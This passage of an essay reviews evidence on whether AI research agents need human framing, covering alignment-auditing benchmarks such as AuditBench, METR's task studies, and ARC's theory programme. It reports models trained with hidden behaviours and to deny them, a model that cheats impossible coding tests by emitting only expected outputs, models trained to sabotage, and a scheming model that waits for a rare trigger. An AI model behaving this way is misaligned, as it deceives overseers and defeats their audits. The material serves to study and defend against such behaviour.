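People usually grouped the heads better than either system by this measure, although their scores were also low. The measure tests whether a group is coherent, but not whether the group's description is true. The case for trusting it also rests partly on the fact that it tends to agree with the human groupings, which it was meant to make unnecessary, and it did not agree with them in the Pythia circuit.

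### Looking for an unknown fault

In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues presented three agents for auditing Anthropic's models. They tested the agents on models in which researchers had planted a fault.

The investigator agent had the most open task, which was to discover a model's hidden goal using conversations, data analysis and interpretability tools. It succeeded in 13% of single runs, but its success rate rose to 42% when Bricken and colleagues pooled the findings of many runs. Repetition could account for much of that gain, since four independent runs with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time.

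Of the other two agents, one built tests for a behaviour that a researcher had already specified, and Bricken and colleagues report that 88% of its tests measured what they should. The other held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours. The 88% and the 13% measure different things, but the agent with the higher figure had been told which behaviour to test for.

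All these results came from a handful of models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular situations. The models were also trained not to admit to their behaviour when asked.

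The investigator was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run it questioned one model until it had written 25,000 tokens (roughly 19,000 words), and then listed ten guesses. It succeeded if another model judged that any of the ten described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools:

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
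| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's side of a conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

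The helper was another language model that wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and ran them all. With it, three otherwise useless tools became the three best. Without it, the agent often ignored its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion without a helper, the agent never used that tool.

Which tool worked best depended on the behaviour. For some behaviours, ordinary conversation was enough, and extra information made the agent worse:

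| Hidden behaviour | Found with chat only | Found with another tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withholds information that could harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64, with Petri summaries |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64, with Petri summaries |
| Is sceptical of AI regulation (one model) | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16, with helper-written text prompts |
| Gives Anthropic researchers only praise (two models) | Rarely | 29 of 32, with helper-assisted user messages |

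Petri, the auditing tool that also tested the retrained models in Anthropic's August study, ran here with its standard scenarios, many of which concern high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those that read them asked about Petri's themes, such as self-preservation. The scenarios had given the agents a framing that was wrong for most of these models.

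How a model had acquired its behaviour affected the agent's success about as much as the tools did. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Tools for examining a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group but did not help on the hardest, where no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Real faults in future models may resemble those in either group or neither.

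### What openness costs

Success rates generally fall from the narrow tasks to the open ones, but it is hard to say by how much because the benchmarks score answers differently. A random guess passes *FIND*'s test of verbal descriptions a third of the time, while AuditBench accepts any of ten guesses. Comparing the agents with people avoids some of this problem. MAIA labelled single units about as well as experts did. On published circuits, agents came close to the experts' explanations, though they may have relied partly on memory. Human teams also played the auditing game that the 2025 investigator faced, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams found the hidden goal. Four teams is a small sample, and each team combines several people's work, so the fairest comparison is with the agent's pooled 42%. Agents still seem to do worse relative to people on more open tasks,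 even though the investigator came a year later than MAIA and ran on a better model.

Agents may do worse on open tasks than on narrow ones partly because of the size of the investigating model and of the model under study. A larger model may be a better investigator. In *FIND*, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.56 to 0.39 at finding concepts unaided, but the two were almost level (0.89 and 0.88) once they had the ten example words and could experiment, so the stronger model partly made up for the missing hint. Sheshadri and colleagues used a small 2025 model as their investigator, and a current one would probably do better. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a course page, summarises an earlier experiment in which explanations improved slowly as the explaining model grew but became much worse as the model being explained grew. Some of the drop in performance may therefore come from the subject's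 size, since the open tasks involve large language models while many of the narrow ones involve toy functions or small networks.

Task design clearly accounts for part of the agents' apparent need for human framing. The helper in AuditBench raised success by about 17 to 23 percentage points only by broadening the agent's search, without any person suggesting what the fault might be. The example words in *FIND* had a similar effect, although people had picked them. An agent that searches too narrowly can therefore look as if it needs human framing when a machine could supply the missing variety. However, people designed and tuned the helpers on models with six of the 14 behaviours, including scepticism of AI regulation, so the reported gains may be somewhat larger than they would be on entirely new faults.

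Even with a broader search, agents failed to identify some behaviors. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. An interpretability tool found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a useful clue, but the agents followed up with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model became more and more excitable as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

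Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis against the evidence but hard to come up with the right one. Their two cases are the best evidence in the field that an agent can fail just because it lacks the right framing. In both, the agent had the relevant facts but not the idea that would have organised them. The suggestion "see whether it cheats on tests" would have turned the audit into a narrow task. But the researchers picked these two examples to illustrate a problem, so the examples do not show what share of the failures had this cause.

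### Planted answers

Even the most open of these audits had an answer that somebody knew in advance, which makes scoring possible but limits what can count as a discovery. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks their models had before training, so an agent that reported a real fault of that kind would still have failed. Anthropic again used planted faults to test its own audits in 2026, training three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data.

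In AuditBench, the researchers had a language model read 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts and look for odd behaviour other than the planted kind. In about a fifth of the sampled transcripts, some models continued past the end of their reply and wrote the user's next message. The researchers traced this to a mistake in their training data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. The fault had been visible in the investigator's own conversations, but the scoring gave no credit for noticing it, and it came to light because the researchers searched separately for other problems.

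Agents have also found behaviour in released models that nobody planted. Bricken and colleagues say that their red-teaming agent found Claude 4's "spiritual bliss" state, a tendency for some long conversations to drift into spiritual themes. Finding this behaviour does not establish whether it is a fault, a curiosity or a sign of something more important.

The question of what counts as an explanation has no planted answer. *FIND* and MAIA treat an explanation as good if it predicts when a component will respond, which leaves out what the rest of the model does with the response. Haklay and colleagues judged explanations first by agreement with experts and then by the effect of swapping components. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) tests whether a language model can use an explanation. Higher scores correlate with better performance on later tasks, but the paper leaves open how well they reflect what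 people would understand.

These standards can conflict. A long list of exceptions may predict a unit's behaviour very well and give a reader no idea what the unit is for. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) adds that the best explanation depends on who is asking. Even among experts who trained together and work on the same project, one may learn more from a diagram and another from text. The paper suggests that language models could sometimes stand in for human users when researchers evaluate explanations. That would make evaluation cheaper, but researchers would first have to establish that models and people find the same explanations helpful.

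## Why the comparison does not isolate the effect of human framing

AI agents have done well on scored problems and exactly stated theorems but badly on open research questions. Kong and colleagues describe the same pattern in research up to June 2026, finding AI strongest on tasks that are structured, grounded and externally checkable, and much weaker on open-ended tasks that need novelty, unwritten knowledge of a field, long chains of reasoning or scientific judgement. The two groups of tasks therefore differ in at least half a dozen ways, and human framing is only one of them, so the comparison does not show that the quality of the agents' work depends on framing.

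### What the framing effect is

For a task *i* and an agent *m*, the framing effect is

*F(i, m) = Q(i, m, framed) − Q(i, m, unframed)*,

where *Q* is the quality of the finished work. In the framed condition, a person supplies the question, its concepts and the measure of success. In the unframed condition, the agent receives only a broad aim and chooses the rest itself. The same judges must apply the same standard to both results, and they must take that standard from the broad aim. If they took it from the human question, an agent that found a better question would lose marks for it.

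Published results usually come from one task, A, with framing and a different task, B, without it. The difference between them has two parts:

*Q(A, framed) − Q(B, unframed) = [Q(A, framed) − Q(B, framed)] + [Q(B, framed) − Q(B, unframed)]*.

The first bracket measures how much better the agent does on A than on B when both have framing. The second is the effect of framing on B.

Here is an invented example, with quality out of 100:

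| Task | With human framing | Without human framing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: speed up a training program | 80 | 80 |
| B: explain why a model flatters its users | 30 | 30 |

Suppose researchers test task A only with framing and task B only without it, and see scores of 80 and 30. They might credit framing with the 50-point gap even if framing makes no difference to either task. If framing would have raised B's score from 30 to 50, they would see the same gap, but framing would explain 20 points of it. They can't tell these cases apart without running B both with and without framing.

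### Where the main studies fall

The studies vary in whether people gave the agent its question and whether a program could score the answer:

| | Automatic score | No automatic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Question given** | Anthropic's two studies of scored alignment problems, PostTrainBench, MLS-Bench, FrontierMath Erdős | The shadow evaluations of Kirgis and colleagues, the 70 open-ended tasks of Fei and colleagues, First Proof, *Into the Unknown* |
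| **Question largely left to the agent** | AuditBench, in part | The AI Scientist, the Purdue agent swarms |

To isolate the effect of giving the question, researchers would have to compare the two rows within one column on the same tasks. No study in the table does this. The experiments with hints varied the method but stayed within the top row.

The best-known contrast, in the top row, is between Claude Opus 4.8's success in Anthropic's August study and its failure in the shadow evaluations. People had chosen the question in both cases, so the contrast provides little evidence about what happens when nobody supplies one.

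The bottom left cell is nearly empty. AuditBench only partly belongs there, because the agents knew they were looking for a hidden behaviour but not what kind. Evaluations without an automatic score are also scarce. Kirgis and colleagues list 12 earlier evaluations and demonstrations with automatically verifiable tasks, but only three that relied on human review.

The table also separates deciding what counts as success, which is part of framing, from letting the agent check its attempts easily, which is not. People usually do both when they give an agent a score. Researchers could separate the two effects by describing the measure to the agent without letting it run the scoring program.

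### Cheap checking and training

Agents can do badly on a clear question when checking an answer takes a lot of resources. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tested them on a range of software and research tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to identify a hidden function when each probe used substantial resources. People had already settled the question and the standard of success, but the agents had no easy way to check whether a guess was right.

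A fixed objective doesn't guarantee success either. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, describes a benchmark in which agents receive an objective and input data, and must deliver code, figures, data and a written report that all agree with one another. The best systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, received full marks on only 20.6% of the tasks. The grading is strict, since a single unmet requirement counts as failure, but the agents were given the objective, so the lack of one can't explain these scores.

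Training is a related confound. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes behaviour that scored well more likely. Developers can do this at scale only on tasks that a program can score. METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggests that models may therefore perform better on automatically checkable tasks than on others. On this account, agents are good at scored tasks because they were trained on such tasks, and they would improve on open tasks if developers found a way to train on those.

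Training can change results substantially even when the questions stay the same. In *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of materials research problems, further training on the subject raised a fairly small open model's score from 36.7% to 55.4%, which is within the margin of error of GPT-6 Astra's 53.7%. The retrained model shares the benchmark's name, so it may have learned the test's format as well as the subject.

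Human judgement could also enter through training. If a company paid thousands of experts to rate research plans and trained a model on the ratings, the model might later need no framing from its user. Comparing the finished agent with and without a human question would not detect the experts' contribution to the framing.

### Length and messiness

Open research questions usually take people longer than benchmark tasks, and agents fail more often on longer tasks. METR models this with the formula

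*p = σ(β · (log h − log t))*,

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time a skilled person needs, and *h* is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The function *σ* turns any number into a probability, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of one hour and *β* is 0.6 (an invented value), with logarithms to base 2. The agent would succeed on about 14% of eight-hour tasks and 1% of tasks that take a month of working hours, even if people had framed every task perfectly. A score helps here too, because it lets the agent tackle a long project through short attempts, as in Anthropic's August study.

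To see what besides length affects success, METR rated its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task involved a novel situation, drew on a limited resource or required real-time coordination. For tasks of equal length, each additional factor lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points.

This is good evidence that something other than length makes realistic work harder for agents, but it doesn't isolate the effect of framing, because the score adds poor specification to unclear feedback, coordination and other kinds of messiness. METR also chose factors it expected to trouble the models of the time, which may exaggerate the relationship.

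The analysis also does not cover tasks as messy as research. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Extending the 8-point rule from the average task to a score of 15 would lower the success rate by about 96 percentage points, which is impossible for any task that starts below 96%. The rule must therefore stop holding at some level of messiness, but METR had no tasks messy enough to show where.

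### The same code under two standards

Programs usually grade well-posed tasks, and experts usually grade ill-posed ones. METR has measured how much this difference matters by having people review code that automatic tests had already graded.

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by AI agents. Each was meant to fix a known problem. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each one without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

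The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each AI model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still on average 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores. The maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

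The task, the model and the code were the same and only the grading standard changed, so a large drop in measured quality can come from the grading alone. The maintainers rejected some code because it failed to fix the problem, and some because it was badly written or broke something else. An agent could likewise beat every older method on a benchmark and still write a paper that an expert would reject. A performance gap recovered of 0.97 is therefore hard to compare with an overall mark of 2 out of 6.

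An earlier and smaller METR study found a larger difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but none of the 15 changes METR's staff reviewed was ready to use. Changes that passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of human work on average.

Neither study shows that agents cannot meet the higher standard. The agents had one attempt each and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code in response to them. The newest model in the 2026 study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

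### Olympiad questions and research questions

On *FrontierScience*, an OpenAI benchmark (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 scored 77% on questions in the style of the international science olympiads, but only 25% on questions from scientists' own research. This gap looks like strong evidence that framing is important.

People had written a definite question for both the olympiad and the research problems. One olympiad problem is to work out the structures of five chemical compounds from clues. One research problem is to determine how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a dye molecule affects its electronic structure, spectrum and reactivity. The research question needs a longer answer, but the model doesn't have to find the question or decide which properties matter. Wang and colleagues list this constrained format as a limitation.

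The scoring also differs. An olympiad answer is a number, expression or short phrase that is either right or wrong. A research answer is graded on a ten-point checklist and counts as correct only if it earns at least seven points. A model that earned six points on every research question would therefore score 0%.

The research questions may also be harder. The scientists designed them to take at least three to five hours, and nobody has measured how well people do on either set. The benchmark never varies the framing, so the 52-point gap is consistent with a large framing effect on real research or with none.

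### Missing human baselines and selective reporting

The same problem affects most work on open questions. In the shadow evaluations, no outside researcher spent six days on either question with the same budget, so we can't tell whether a capable newcomer would have written a much better paper or one that the original authors would also have rejected.

How capable an agent looks depends heavily on whether it is compared with someone who knows the project or with a skilled outsider. When METR tried a few tasks from its own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents did worse than expected from the maintainers' times, but about as well as expected from the contractors' times. Researchers who wrote an unpublished paper know their project extremely well, and they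 may bring background knowledge to it that never appears in the question.

Even expert approval needs a baseline. METR could tell that a score of 100% was unrealistic only because the maintainers also reviewed human-written changes. The NeurIPS experiment with two committees showed that conference reviewing is similarly unreliable.

Selective reporting can widen the gap further. Suppose two teams each try ten problems and solve two. One team works on exact theorems and announces only its two successes, while the other works on open questions and publishes all ten attempts. Readers would see success rates of 100% and 20%, although the teams did equally well. Announcements of AI proofs in mathematics resemble the first team's reporting, and the shadow evaluations resemble the second's.

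Benchmarks often have the opposite bias. Wang and colleagues discarded or rewrote questions that OpenAI's internal models could already answer, so such models tend to fail the questions that remain. We can't assume that this cancels the bias from announcements, because nobody knows the size of either bias.

### How quickly the evidence ages

Results about AI agents also go out of date quickly. METR found that the time horizon on its tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, it would grow elevenfold in two years. A failure in mid-2026 is therefore weak evidence that agents will still fail in 2028, unless general progress doesn't affect the cause.

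It matters whether agents are only behind on open-ended work or are also improving at it more slowly. METR illustrates this with OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. If the horizon doubles every 218 days, a successor would reach one working month in about 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon to reflect realistic work would add only 0.6 years, but doubling the doubling time would add another 4.8 years.

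The best evidence that agents merely lag on open-ended work comes from METR's messiness study. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier and the tidier halves. METR found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. The newest agents in *Into the Unknown* also did much better than Claude Opus 4.8. METR adds that the lack of automatic scores may not be a lasting barrier if language models can judge subjective work well enough to provide a training signal.

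Some evidence of slower progress comes from the same code reviews that revealed the difference in standards. Maintainers' approval of AI-written code rose more slowly than scores on the automatic tests, by about 10 percentage points a year. However, the standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR counted only the leading models, the difference fell to 4 points, with a much larger standard error. In *FrontierScience*, GPT-5.2 did no better on the research questions than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, even though GPT-5.2 used a higher reasoning setting.

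Progress can also be uneven among the newest models. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) tests whether agents can reach the conclusions of published medical reviews. Scores run from 0 to 1 and reflect how accurate an agent's claims are and how many of the reviews' findings they cover. The best score rose from 0.337 when the benchmark first appeared to 0.411 in September 2026, but the next-best new model scored only 0.324. The later test used recent reviews, so results from the two dates may not be strictly comparable.

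A more general reason to expect a lasting gap is that developers improve what they can measure. If experts agree about what good work is but grading it takes a lot of work, trained judges may eventually make measurement much easier. But when experts disagree about what good work is, developers have no agreed signal to train on and no reliable way to tell whether a new model has improved. All the evidence of steady progress comes from tasks with an accepted standard, so although it is a reasonable guide to other such tasks, it is a poor guide to questions whose standard is in dispute.

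### An experiment that would isolate framing

A direct test would give the same agent the same broad aim with and without a human framing. It could work as follows:

1. Collect 40 unfinished research projects. Before each project settles on a question, its researchers write down the broad aim, such as "find out whether we can control a model's personality". Later they record the question, definitions and measure they chose, along with a plausible framing they rejected.
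2. Write four briefs for each project. All contain the broad aim. One adds nothing, one adds the researchers' chosen framing, one adds the framing they rejected, and one adds a framing that a separate AI agent produced.
3. Ask an independent panel to write an automatic test for each project from the broad aim alone. In half of the runs, the agent may submit its work to this test up to ten times. It receives a number but no description of what the number measures.
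4. Keep the model, scaffold, time and budget the same in every run. Give some of the briefs to human researchers who are new to the project.
5. Put all the reports into a common format, and mix in the original researchers' own papers. Experts who had no part in the framing then grade everything, without knowing who wrote it, on how far it advances the broad aim.

The difference in results between the first two briefs within each project, averaged across projects, estimates the framing effect. Comparing runs with and without the automatic test shows how much of the gap comes from checking. Without the limit of ten submissions, an agent might work out the panel's idea of success from the scores.

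The other two briefs show what kind of framing helps. If an AI-written framing works as well as the researchers' own, the agents need a framing, but a human doesn't have to write it. If the framing the researchers rejected works equally well, the agents may benefit from having any definite question, and which question the researchers choose matters less than it seems.

If the difference in score between two briefs typically varies across projects by about 1.5 points on a six-point scale, 40 projects would give a standard error of 0.24 points, small enough to reliably detect an average effect of about two-thirds of a point. The experiment would need 320 agent runs. Agents running Opus 4.8 spent roughly $1,200 per run on model use in the shadow evaluations, and at that rate the model fees would total about $384,000. Expert grading would probably cost more, since a careful review can take days.

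The experiment depends on the experts agreeing, at least roughly, about which reports advance the aim. A pilot could measure this by having two experts grade the same reports from a few projects. If their grades were almost unrelated, more agent runs would not help, because there would be no shared standard of quality for measuring the effect of framing.

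## What follows for the value of conceptual alignment theory

Nobody has yet isolated the effect of human framing on AI agents' work, but researchers and funders still have to decide how much effort to put into conceptual alignment theory. One view is that better agents make good framings more valuable, because agents can do more with them. Another is that later systems will also frame problems and will surpass today's theory. Some researchers think people need theory mainly to judge what agents produce. Others would automate the checkable parts of alignment research first and use the results to make conceptual work safe to automate. A person can hold several of these views at once, since they differ mostly over which abilities agents will gain first.

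### What a human framing adds

Economists call two goods complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. They call them substitutes if it lowers that demand, as with butter and margarine. Cheap AI research could affect the value of human framings either way, and a simple model shows when:

*value of a human framing = s × max(0, h − r)*.

Here *s* is the chance that agents solve a correctly framed problem, *h* is the chance that the human framing is right, and *r* is the chance that the agents' own framing is right. Agents succeed with probability *s × h* if they use the human framing and *s × r* if they frame the problem themselves. The value of the human framing is the difference between these probabilities. It can't fall below zero, because people can discard a framing that is worse than the agents' own.

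If *h* is 0.3, the model gives these values:

| Agents | *s* | *r* | Value of the human framing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak at solving and at framing | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Strong at solving, weak at framing | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.225 |
| Strong at solving, nearly as good as people at framing | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.018 |

The numbers are only illustrative. If agents improve only at solving problems, the human framing becomes 4.5 times as valuable. If they also catch up at framing, it loses most of its value. With *s* at 0.9, *r* would have to rise from 0.05 to above about 0.24 for the human framing to be worth less than it was with weak agents.

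Most of the evidence from 2024–2026 is about *s*, which has been high on some scored problems and low on open questions. There is little evidence about *r*, because even the systems that chose their own questions worked in fields where people had already settled the concepts. Nobody has measured *h* for alignment theory. The model leaves out timing, the difficulty of judging results, and the option of combining human and AI framings.

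### Stating alignment problems for provers

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* proposes a plan based on the idea that agents make framings more valuable. It predicts a period in which AI systems write formal proofs at a nearly superhuman level but still plan long projects poorly. The bottleneck would then be posing questions rather than solving them, so the post advises theorists to have precise questions ready. It estimates that the field has two to three months to prepare, and says theoretical results must be formally verified.

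The work would go roughly like this:

1. A theorist writes a definition and a claim about it in a formal language such as Lean.
2. An AI system tries to prove or refute the claim.
3. A proof checker verifies the result.
4. The theorist decides whether the formal claim captures what people care about, and revises it if it does not.

*Asking the Right Question* (2026) recommends this division of labour because a person has to check only the formal statement, not hundreds of pages of argument. This saves the most work when people already agree on what the informal claim means. A number theorist checking the formal version of a conjecture knows what the conjecture means, but perhaps nobody has decided what "the machine accepts correction" means.

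AI provers could also help theorists test definitions quickly. Suppose a theorist wants a machine whose choices never depend on whether pressing its off-switch works, but which will also accept a small loss to repair the switch. A prover could show that the two conditions conflict, since a repair brings a loss and changes only whether pressing the switch works. The theorist would learn within minutes that one condition must be dropped, but would still have to decide which one. All four AI systems in the second First Proof batch did something similar when they refuted a claim about a newly defined geometric complex.

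The main objection is that formalising the problem is the hard part. *a list of things i might do with a proof oracle* describes a hypothetical machine that can formalise a problem stated as loosely as an olympiad question and then prove it. A commenter called this a highly non-trivial assumption, and doubted that anything short of a strongly superhuman intelligence could formalise some of the items on the list. The author replied that the list was only meant to show that provers would be of some use, and estimated that two or three items were practical.

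Some researchers argue that anyone who could define "aligned" in mathematics would have solved most of the problem already. That is a good reason not to wait for a theorem that certifies a whole AI system, but smaller results can still be useful. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research include attempts to formalise what it means to defend a model against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) hopes that learning theory will put alignment problems in more tractable terms by supplying impossibility results and early indicators of failure.

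Weak-to-strong generalisation is the best example so far of a framing that gained value as agents improved. Researchers introduced the problem and its metric, "performance gap recovered", in 2023, when agents could do little with either. By 2026, agents could try hundreds of methods and score them on that metric, but this did not settle what a high score is evidence of.

### Precise and vague questions at ARC

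The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, has a reputation for unusually abstract work, according to the visitor's account *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). Its programme includes some questions that agents could probably work on now and others that nobody has managed to state.

Mike Winer of ARC described the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), speaking for himself rather than the organisation. Researchers would watch a model's training and record the structure that appears. They would use that structure to estimate, from the model's weights, how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to lower the estimate. The advantage over testing is that nobody first has to see a catastrophe, or even a single sample of catastrophic behaviour.

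ARC calls such estimates "mechanistic", meaning roughly that they don't rely on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Winer's example is to estimate how many of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Each such number scores +1 and every other number scores −1, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 with +1 and 480 with −1, the total is 40. A pollster would divide 40 by 1,000 and estimate an average of 0.04 for the whole range. A mechanistic estimator would use an average of zero for the unchecked numbers, because there is no known reason to expect an excess either way, and would therefore divide 40 by 2³⁰ to get about 0.00000004.

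The distinction matters for a model that behaves well whenever it might be under observation. The pollster's method would extrapolate from the good behaviour. But Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", and the other parts of the plan vary just as much in how well anyone can state them:

| Part of the plan | State in June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Estimating a network's average output from its weights | Precise problem. For a simple type of network with typical random weights, ARC's method beats sampling |
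| Using structure in trained networks to improve the estimates | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
| Handling real-world inputs | Recently became a series of bounded technical questions, mostly untouched |
| Defining the behaviour to aim for | No definition. Winer calls it the most neglected part |
| Detecting good outputs that a model produces for the wrong reasons | No mathematically well-defined conjecture |

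The first part is already a scored problem in ARC's public White-Box Estimation Challenge, where entrants estimate the average output of random eight-layer networks. Winer says that researchers can easily divide this kind of work among different academic specialists, and they should be able to give pieces of it to AI agents too. Better agents would help much less with the last two parts, where a definition is missing.

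Even solving the precise parts may not produce a safe system. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, has written a sequence about the obstacles to the full plan, which he thinks has almost no chance of success. One obstacle is that a scheming model could wait to cause a catastrophe until it saw an extremely rare signal, such as the factors of a number that nobody can yet factorise. Its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe on ordinary inputs would then be tiny, but anyone who found the factors could trigger one.

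### How theorists use AI

Theorists already use language models, but mostly for the parts of their work that are easiest to state. In March 2026, somebody on the forum LessWrong asked how much AI was contributing to agent foundations, the attempt to define notions such as agency and optimisation in mathematical terms. One researcher replied that a colleague tried to hand work to language models about once a day. According to the researcher, the models were best at finding known facts, often wrote useful code, and occasionally completed a technically dense proof whose idea was simple. The reply said they were almost always useless for anything novel, producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together.

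That is the experience of one pair of researchers with models now at least two generations old. It fits the pattern in mathematics, where agents found proofs for given theorems more readily than they recognised a useful change of perspective.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, which for now means researchers working with extensive AI assistance. ARC is hiring an "automation lead" to build better tools, organise its use of AI and secure access to models and computing power. So ARC is betting that its framing will become more useful as agents improve.

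Clear cases of an AI system solving an open problem in alignment theory are hard to find. Christiano says that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining those in AlgZoo, its collection of very small trained networks, would be a huge milestone. A commenter replied, claiming to have calculated the accuracy of a 432-parameter AlgZoo network exactly from its weights, but the code is private, so readers can't check this. Christiano notes that ARC has a fairly precise sense of what "explain" means, which is how it knows that its own work is unfinished. A precise standard also makes it easier to assess claims made by other people or by AI agents.

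Another commenter questioned the framing. Whether an employee acted as the manager intended depends on the purpose of the request, facts the manager didn't know, and the effects on other people. Likewise, a complete account of a model's computation would not show which parts matter for alignment. Christiano plans to start with computations, where questions have an exact meaning, and move on later to things people can observe. The last step is to refer to hidden features of the world that have no good definition. He considers this step philosophically tangled and says his ideas about it are far from complete.

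### Whether later systems will frame problems themselves

If agents will soon frame problems as well as people do, a theorist who spends five years on a definition may finish after the definition has stopped mattering. Carlsmith gives some reasons to expect rapid progress. He finds frontier models are already better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and conceptual work doesn't have to wait for slow physical experiments.

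Researchers have started to test conceptual reasoning directly. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* describes a dataset of positions, critiques of those positions, and expert ratings of more than 1,000 critiques. The idea is that experts can judge whether a critique is good even when they can't agree on the conclusion. They rate each critique on seven criteria, including its strength, its correctness and how central its target is to the position.

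A model rates the same critiques, and its score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings *m* and the experts' average overall ratings *e*:

*score = 100 × cov(m, e) / (σ(m) × σ(e))*.

The numerator, the covariance, measures how much the two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Dividing by their standard deviations puts the result on a scale from −100 to 100. Epoch AI, which publishes models' results, reports that the benchmark's developers estimate the practical ceiling at about 85, because the experts don't fully agree with one another. The developers based this estimate on around 50 arguments that four to six people had rated independently.

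The score measures how well a model ranks critiques, not how strictly it rates them. If experts rate three critiques 2, 4 and 6 and a model rates them 7, 8 and 9, the model gets a perfect 100 even though all its ratings are too high. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants an AI referee, since automated reviewers of research papers have tended to be too lenient. Emery Cooper rated the great majority of the critiques. Other experts checked her ratings, but a model can still do well partly by matching her judgment.

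DTBench, another such test, appears in Anthropic's description of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which combines several of these tests. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions where someone has accurately predicted the model's behaviour or where the model interacts with near copies of itself. A typical problem of this kind is whether to cooperate with a copy that will reason the same way. The philosophical subject is unusual, but the model chooses from a given set of answers.

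These tests are evidence that experts can grade parts of conceptual work consistently. If they can, developers can train models on those parts, which supports the view that agents will catch up. But people supplied every position, critique and question in the tests. A model could excel at judging these and still never think of a distinction that a field needs, so the scores are weak evidence about *r*.

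The case for doing theory before AI can help with it predates today's systems. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for starting early even if smarter-than-human AI was decades away. It held that building aligned systems requires theory that building misaligned ones does not.

Christiano's version of the argument assumes much tighter deadlines. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. In that case, he expects that even a good effort to buy time would gain months or years, not decades. AI systems would help, but unevenly. Their conceptual research might remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance, and people might not understand solutions in unfamiliar fields quickly enough to trust them. Theory done in advance would then save time when little was available.

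He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and estimates that its work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. These are personal estimates by the person who runs ARC, but they show that a small chance of a useful framing can justify the work if the stakes are high enough, even if AI will probably overtake it.

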